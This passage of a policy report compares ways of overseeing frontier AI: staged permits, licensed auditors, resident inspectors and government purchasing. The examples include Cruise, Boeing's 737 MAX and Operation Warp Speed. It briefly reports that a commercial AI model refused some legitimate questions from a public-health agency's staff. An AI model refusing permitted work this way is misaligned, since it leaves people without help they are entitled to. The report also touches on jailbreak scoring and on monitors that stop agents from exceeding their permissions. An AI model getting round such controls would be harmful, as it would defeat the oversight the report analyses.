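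A permit system may also favour large firms, which can afford lawyers and testing staff. Anthropic's framework would exempt smaller developers by covering only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). But a small company with an unusually dangerous model would also be exempt. A threshold based on what the model can do would cover that company, but someone would have to pay for the testing. The government could run those tests for free, as NIST does for face recognition.

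The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has agreed how safe a model must be. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, thinks requiring perfect safeguards might rule out useful frontier models altogether. After the June dispute, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale that would score jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily people can find them.

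A regulator could start with the narrower question of whether a model gives an attacker much more help than the models already on sale. Fable 5 would have passed that test if Anthropic's own results were right. But a series of models could each pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, so the law would also need a fixed limit. Anthropic's draft bill has one. According to Baker Botts, a judge could stop a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control might foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A risk of that size would be hard to prove before any harm had occurred, and a judge would probably depend heavily on whichever experts had seen the model.

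For now, the evidence seems to support requiring a short review of the most capable models before release, and letting the reviewer block a release over a specific and serious finding. It also seems to support a stricter review before anyone publishes a model's weights. Developers could not meet a requirement to prove general safety, because the tests cannot show it.

### California's driverless cars

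A regulator can also give permission in stages. California did this for driverless cars and split the work between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether a vehicle could drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether it could carry passengers. The table shows the main steps for a driverless taxi under the rules as they stood in 2023.

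| Stage | Agency | What the company could do | Main conditions and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Drive on public roads with a trained person ready to take over | $5 million in insurance or an equivalent; collision reports within 10 days; yearly reports of when the automated system had to be switched off |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody at the wheel | The same reports; a link to a remote operator; notice to local authorities; a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
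| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Carry passengers for free | A DMV driverless testing permit; experience on the road; quarterly reports |
| Deployment | DMV | Operate commercially in approved places and conditions | Test results; a recorder covering the 30 seconds before a crash; approval for significant changes |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Charge fares | A DMV deployment permit; a passenger safety plan; quarterly reports on trips |

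The DMV relied on the company's own tests and certification that the vehicle was safe, rather than giving the cars a driving test, so the system depended on honest reporting. The yearly reports were also a poor way to compare companies, because each company decided for itself when to switch off the automation, and some drove on much easier roads than others.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through all these stages in San Francisco. It received its driverless testing permit in October 2020 and a deployment permit in September 2021. In June 2022 the CPUC let it charge fares, but only with up to 30 cars, at night, in part of the city, at no more than 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. Regulators could therefore see how the cars behaved on quiet streets before allowing them into heavy traffic.

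On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected, citing dozens of reports of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews, but the city had no power over the permits. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV said that the video ended before the dragging, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it got the full recording only on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown everything. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired found that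 Cruise staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, with immediate effect and no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the CPUC suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. Cruise could still test with drivers, and the DMV told it how to apply for reinstatement. The penalties came later. Cruise paid $112,500 to the CPUC in 2024, then $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, which held the same kinds of permits, kept expanding.

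The staged permits let the DMV respond without banning Cruise, since the agency could move the company back to an earlier stage. They did not prevent the accident or get the truth to the DMV quickly.

### Which AI releases could be staged

AI agents are the closest match to driverless cars, because they act in the world and their mistakes leave records. A regulator could first allow an agent to work only in a sandbox, then with a person approving each important action, and later on its own within limits on spending, tools and websites. The developer would report every unauthorised action within a few days, and a serious one would return the agent to the previous stage. Models change much faster than cars, so the permit would have to define which updates need a new review, or the developer could change the agent completely after it had passed.

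Hosted models without such tools can also go first to a small group of users. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5. In June the government took over part of the choice of users by approving the organisations that could use the model. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who supports extensive testing, objected: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Published criteria would address some of that concern, as they did in California, where Cruise and Waymo both knew what the next permit required.

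Staged release works less well against deliberate misuse. A hospital or bank with early access may discover that a model makes mistakes, but is unlikely to try to build a weapon with it. Months without an incident among trusted users are therefore weak evidence of what criminals would do, and the regulator would still need adversarial tests before opening access to everyone.

The only real way to stage an open-weight release is for the developer to host the model for a period before publishing its weights. Moonshot planned at most eleven days between launching Kimi K3 and releasing its weights. A regulator could require a longer period and make publication depend on what testers find during that time.

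## Licensing and supervising private auditors

A public body without enough specialists to inspect AI developers can require the developers to hire outside auditors, whom it licenses and supervises. An audit can check whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, or only whether the developer follows it, in which case a company with a weak plan can pass every year.

### Illinois: compulsory audits without a licence

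Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The audit rules cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from 1 January 2028 these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. The law uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as Anthropic's draft bill.

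The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, but the state does not license auditors. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained in committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Senators then clarified who could carry out an audit, and Curran became a co-sponsor. The industry group TechNet still objected that private firms would make highly subjective judgements.

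The lead auditor signs a report on the developer's controls and any serious departures from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials therefore read a version the developer has edited, though the developer must keep the full report. If the developer has broken its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the audit rules cover, bad publicity may well be the greater deterrent.

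### California: approved auditors, but no duty to hire one

California, by contrast, has set standards for auditors without requiring developers to use an auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to this effect on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with rules on independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks.

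The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application rules. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs, and these must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it need not include what it found at a particular developer.

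An early version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to have their models certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, in a lawsuit over an injury, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence in such a lawsuit. The change removes a temptation to shop around for the easiest certifier, but it leaves developers little reason to pay for a demanding one.

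California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year carrying out the July 2025 version of AB 1405, a bill on supervising auditors, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

### The federal proposal

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require audits by licensed auditors. CAISI would issue the licences, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would need an audit every six months, and auditors would have full access to the developers' records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

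Trahan's office argues that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough, so the science has to develop quickly. Private firms can hire faster and pay more, but they compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer a lenient auditor to an inventive one.

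In July, Obernolte introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing and divide developers into two groups. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit against their own frameworks, by an auditor who would not need a licence. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

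Developers would be audited only if they met both financial tests, so a heavily funded laboratory with no product to sell would be exempt. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper training allowed smaller companies to build models with dangerous abilities.

The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to estimate the chance of a disaster and the value of benefits such as future medicines, and few safety specialists are qualified to do both. A very useful model could also pass despite a risk that many people would refuse to accept.

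The rule on losing a licence is better designed. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer had failed to carry out. This would give auditors a strong reason to document the problems they find, though some might list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

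The June draft did not require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations, as Transformer's opinion article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. The article says a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that an auditor had found too dangerous. The auditor's report would then be evidence in a court case, and the model could stay on sale until a judge acted.

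| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Nobody, under these two laws | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and two financial thresholds |
| Public body in charge | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Government Operations Agency | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
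| Public approval of the auditor | None | Registration; optional designation as an IVO | Licence for those assessing the largest developers |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| Who sees the results | The public and the state, in redacted form | The law does not require publication | The Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in to IVO reports |
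| Status in early December 2026 | Law; first audits due from 2028 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Not enacted |

In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the bill, passes to Democratic control in January, and Frank Pallone is likely to become its chairman (Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Like the CREATE AI Act, the bill lapses unless it becomes law by then. Illinois's law would accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

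### What the developers have promised

Six companies have agreed to have an external auditor, although no law requires one. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

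Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. Clayton said in October that the government must make sure the companies act on their commitments, and named incident reporting as a central priority, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force could still propose standards for external auditors. Without them, two companies could both claim to have been audited even if one auditor had spent months examining the models and the other had only read the company's policies.

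Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let third-party evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could see how staff use a model before its release and notice changes between annual audits. But both promises are voluntary, so either company could end the arrangement if an evaluator became inconvenient.

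### When the audited company pays

The usual objection to private auditing is that an auditor who depends on a client's money will hesitate to criticise the client. Bans on success fees and shared investments reduce this problem, but the client can still replace a critical auditor when the contract ends.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this matters. The state required factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a trial with the regulator at 473 plants. Half kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements rechecked. In the second year, they were also paid for accuracy.

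Auditors chosen by the factories tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, even when it was higher. Auditors assigned to plants under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and their plants cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Measuring smoke a second time is also much easier than checking a judgement about whether an AI agent might escape its controls.

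None of the three American texts has the state assign auditors. Illinois could add this fairly easily, because large developers must already pay a share of its agency's administrative costs. The agency could collect the audit fee in the same way, choose the auditor and pay it directly. State assignment would work badly if only two or three firms were competent, but even then the state could stop a developer from dismissing an auditor that had criticised it.

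Rotating auditors is a weaker remedy. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law has required the lead partner on a public company's audit to change after five years. A new person is less attached to the client and to earlier judgements, but needs time to understand the business. An AI company's systems change every few months, so if its auditors also changed often, there could never be anyone outside the company who understood those systems well.

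Lawsuits could also make auditors more careful, but the Great American AI Act draft would protect IVOs from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited. Some protection may be justified, since few firms could insure against a billion-dollar disaster. Full immunity seems too generous, however. Congress could instead cap an auditor's liability and lift the cap in cases of fraud or gross negligence.

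Public inspection of the auditors is probably the most useful addition. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies' accounts. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board often picks risky audits, so the figure for all audits may be lower. But these were established firms applying detailed standards, and AI auditors have less experience and much vaguer standards. A public body inspecting them would need its own specialists to repeat some of their tests, so licensing saves the government less work than it appears to.

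### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows what can happen when a public body delegates more than it can supervise. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long let some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. At first the FAA appointed them individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. In 2009 it authorised Boeing to run its own certification unit, with members who were selected by Boeing and reported to Boeing managers. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

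The 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, it moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when two kinds of measurement indicated a problem. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where a reading from a single sensor could make it move the tail repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time. Some FAA engineers responsible for the plane did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

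False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. In September 2020 the House transportation committee published a harsher account. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew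 about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

The committee also found cases where FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, so more public inspectors would not have been enough without managers willing to support them. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary, however, had concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA could not do without it.

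Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and the law forbids managers from interfering with their work. The agency also has to review critical safety assumptions itself before it delegates related work. In 2019, it had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue the certificates again, in alternate weeks.

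Outside AI auditors would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but they could also miss a late change. A developer might give a model new tools a week after the annual audit, just as Boeing strengthened MCAS after the FAA had formed its view of the system. The licensing body could require developers to report such changes immediately, and its own staff could examine the most dangerous ones.

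### Resident nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies much less on private checkers. It began placing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each site normally has at least two resident inspectors, who read logs, attend meetings, watch repairs and walk through the plant. Specialists visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection and security.

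The inspectors are federal employees and may stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The operator must give them office space and the same immediate access to the plant that its regular staff have, and may not warn workers that an inspector is coming. Nuclear companies pay for most of the NRC's work through compulsory fees, but an operator cannot choose its inspector or withhold fees over a bad report. The NRC publishes most inspection reports and can order a reactor to shut down.

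Like a resident inspector, an evaluator embedded at an AI company would have the advantage of being there every day. To be as independent, the evaluator would also need a public employer and a legal right to enter. Placing two inspectors at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take only twelve people. They would be hard to recruit because the companies want the same specialists, and they would need strict rules on trade secrets and on taking a job with the company they inspected. They could not repeat every test, but they could check that an auditor had seen the current model and that staff were not using a more powerful one internally without the promised safeguards.

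Inspectors who live near a plant and see it every day can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only an inner lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. NRC staff at the plant had known about acid deposits on the lid but had not recognised how serious they were. The previous autumn, the agency had also let the operator delay an inspection shutdown by about six weeks.

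## Buying and using AI as a government

A government that buys AI can make access to the company a condition of the sale, whereas a public inspector needs legal authority to enter. It can accept bids only from companies that meet its security rules, and write testing rights and limits on use into the contract. It can also try the system on government work before relying on it, monitor its performance, and stop paying if it fails. None of this requires new legislation, but it binds only companies that want to sell to the government.

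### One purchase, step by step

The Pentagon's purchase of Anthropic's model Claude shows who does what when a government buys and uses AI. The purchase ended in a lawsuit, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) documents much of what happened.

| Step | Body responsible | What happened with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for the company; FedRAMP and the Pentagon for the cloud service | Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting; approval in June 2025 for the most sensitive unclassified data |
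| Contract terms | The contracting officer and the office that wants the system | A July 2025 agreement with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, worth up to $200 million over two years; a usage policy that the platform companies supplying Claude also accepted |
| Acceptance test | The agency that will use the system | In a separate civilian case, the commercial version refused some of a health agency's prompts |
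| Monitoring | The agency that uses the system | The government version, Claude Gov, recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see |
| Termination | The contracting officer, or in this case the Secretary of War | The Pentagon cancelled its contracts in March 2026 |

At FedRAMP's highest level, assessors check a cloud service against about 400 security controls. A buyer can expect a service that passes to be hard to break into, but the assessors don't check whether its AI model gives wrong or dangerous answers.

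The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention bought the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, which refused some of its staff's questions. A disease specialist's questions can look much like those of someone planning an attack. If the agency had first tested the model on a few hundred of its real questions, it would probably have found the refusals before its staff did. Anthropic and its partners later fixed the problem.

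Anthropic's usage policy for military work barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not enforce the policy technically or see how the Pentagon used the model, so only the Pentagon could notice a breach.

### American and British rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, set civilian agencies' main duties on AI in two memoranda in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in realistic conditions and assess its likely effects in writing. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who oversee it and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using such systems, although an agency's chief AI officer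 can waive a requirement.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases that agencies have put out to bid since October 2025. Contracts must allow continued testing and monitoring, and vendors may not train their commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's risks and limits. If a vendor fails to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

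The April rules depend on how an agency uses a model, not on what the model can do. An agency does not have to apply any of the high-impact checks to a frontier model with dangerous hacking abilities if staff only use it to summarise letters. Both April memoranda exclude national security systems, so neither memorandum would have settled the argument over Claude.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, has a platform called USAi where agencies can try several companies' models. GSA is also working with CAISI on how to evaluate the AI that agencies buy. Shared tests would spare each agency from writing its own tests, but an agency would still have to try the model on its own work.

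Britain's AI Playbook, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025, gives civil servants ten principles. They include keeping meaningful human control, using AI securely, managing a system throughout its life and involving procurement staff from the start. The playbook is guidance, with no penalties for departments that don't follow it. But central departments have a firmer duty to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public.

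Public auditors have found that governments struggle even to list the AI they use. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data. In July 2025 it found that 11 agencies had nearly doubled their AI uses in a year, from 571 to 1,110, and that their uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282. In January 2026 it criticised four large buyers, including the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, for not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

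Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI. By January 2025, departments had published only 33 of the required transparency records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. These audits mostly cover paperwork and management. They are fairly good evidence that agencies comply slowly, but they cannot show how often government AI systems have harmed people or how many failures testing has prevented.

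### How much leverage the state has

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. That is about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue, which Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts at $4.59 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which Anthropic takes in the agreement's full $200 million in about 26 hours.

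Government agency contracts accounted for less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. This is partly because developers have offered the government very low prices. In August 2025, GSA arranged access to Claude for all three branches for a nominal $1, a price that gives the government little leverage from threatening to take its business elsewhere.

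Future spending could be larger. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. If a tenth of that went to frontier models, the $10 billion would equal about 15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but several developers would share it. The government is therefore unlikely to get a leading developer to change how it trains its models through purchasing power alone. The government can more easily get a separate version for its own use, better documentation or a longer test, which cost the developer little.

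The state has far more influence over a developer's other customers. Many large companies do some defence work, and they may drop a supplier if using it endangers their contracts. Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

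In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" term.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any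 business with it, even business unrelated to military work. The formal supply-chain risk designations followed in early March under two laws.

The government mainly argues that vendors should not decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, has objected that its terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, work done by many companies in the military's supply chain (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The government also feared that Anthropic might build its restrictions into the model, which could then refuse an order during an operation.

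Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Seventeen former national security officials supporting Anthropic told the appeals court that no company could promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

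The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no proper chance to respond, and exceeded its authority under the defence procurement law behind one of the designations. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could access a system after delivery. Lin also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation.

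On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), so a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). That is true of every AI developer, so the ruling may reach well beyond this case. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as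 supply chain risk*).

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as binding. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

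The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing a supplier whose terms suit it, and Lin noted that nobody disputed its right to do so. Its case for restricting what contractors may use is much weaker, at least where a developer has stated its limits openly and offered to leave. Other developers can also see from the designation that limits on military use can cost them far more than the military's own business.

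A company's terms of service are a poor place for rules about war, because the company can change them and the buyer can switch to a competitor that doesn't impose them. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own directive. A limit in an act of Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

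### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the US government used its purchasing power to get a product that did not yet exist. On 15 May it announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to obtain 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped Moderna design its vaccine. For Operation Warp Speed, it organised a network of trial sites and helped several companies run trials that measured success in similar ways. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the health department, paid for development and factories. The Defense Department handled much of the contracting, used its priority powers to get scarce supplies to manufacturers, and planned distribution. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided whether the vaccines could be given to the public.

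Warp Speed backed three vaccine technologies, with two companies working on each. The table shows the main early US commitments, including development money.

| Company | Technology | Early commitment | Doses in first order | Outcome in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | 100 million | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | About $2.5 billion | 100 million | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
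| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | About $1.5 billion | 100 million | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | 300 million | Never authorised |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | 100 million | Authorised July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | About $2 billion | 100 million | Never authorised |

These commitments come to nearly $11 billion, and later orders added several billion more. Spreading the money made a complete failure much less likely. If each of six vaccines had a 30% chance of success and their results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Vaccines that share a technology can fail for the same reason, so Warp Speed backed more than one kind.

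The contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer paid for its own development and would receive $19.50 a dose only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. Moderna got public money at every stage. Both companies began their final trials on 27 July, with more than 70,000 volunteers between them, and manufactured doses while the trials were running. Companies normally wait for the results before making large quantities. By paying for early production, the government risked having to throw the doses away, but it did not have to shorten the trials.

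Moderna's vaccine was authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Production was slower than planned, and by the end of January 2021 Pfizer and Moderna had released about 64 million doses. A Baltimore factory with a large federal contract contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Johnson & Johnson had to discard enough vaccine for up to 15 million doses, and the FDA kept the factory's output off the market until the agency had reviewed it.

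### How the FDA stayed apart from the buyer

The FDA and BARDA belong to the same department, so the FDA's separation from the buyer depended more on procedure and people than on law. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, helped plan Warp Speed but left the project within days of its launch to keep his role as regulator. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, stepped aside from that job while she led the project's work on treatments.

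The FDA also published its standard before anyone knew the results. In June 2020 it asked for a vaccine to cut cases by at least half in a large trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. In October it added that at least half the volunteers should have two months of follow-up after their last dose. The White House resisted this addition for about two weeks because it made a decision before the November election almost impossible. Independent boards monitored the trials, so neither the companies nor the government could see early results and stop a trial when they looked favorable.

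On 10 December the FDA's outside advisers discussed Pfizer's vaccine data in public and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. The next day, according to press reports, the president's chief of staff told the FDA's commissioner to authorise the vaccine by that evening or resign. The commissioner disputed this account. Any such threat could have changed the timing by only a few hours, because the evidence had already met a published standard.

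### A purchase commitment for safety technology

A similar commitment for AI would suit a narrow product that buyers already need. One candidate is a monitor that stops an AI agent before it exceeds its permissions. UK AISI could have used one in its July 2026 hacking tests. GSA, acting for every federal agency, might offer $200 million for the first monitor that works. A company that thought it had a 20% chance of winning could reasonably spend up to $40 million trying. The prize is only about a day's revenue for Anthropic, but it would transform a small security company.

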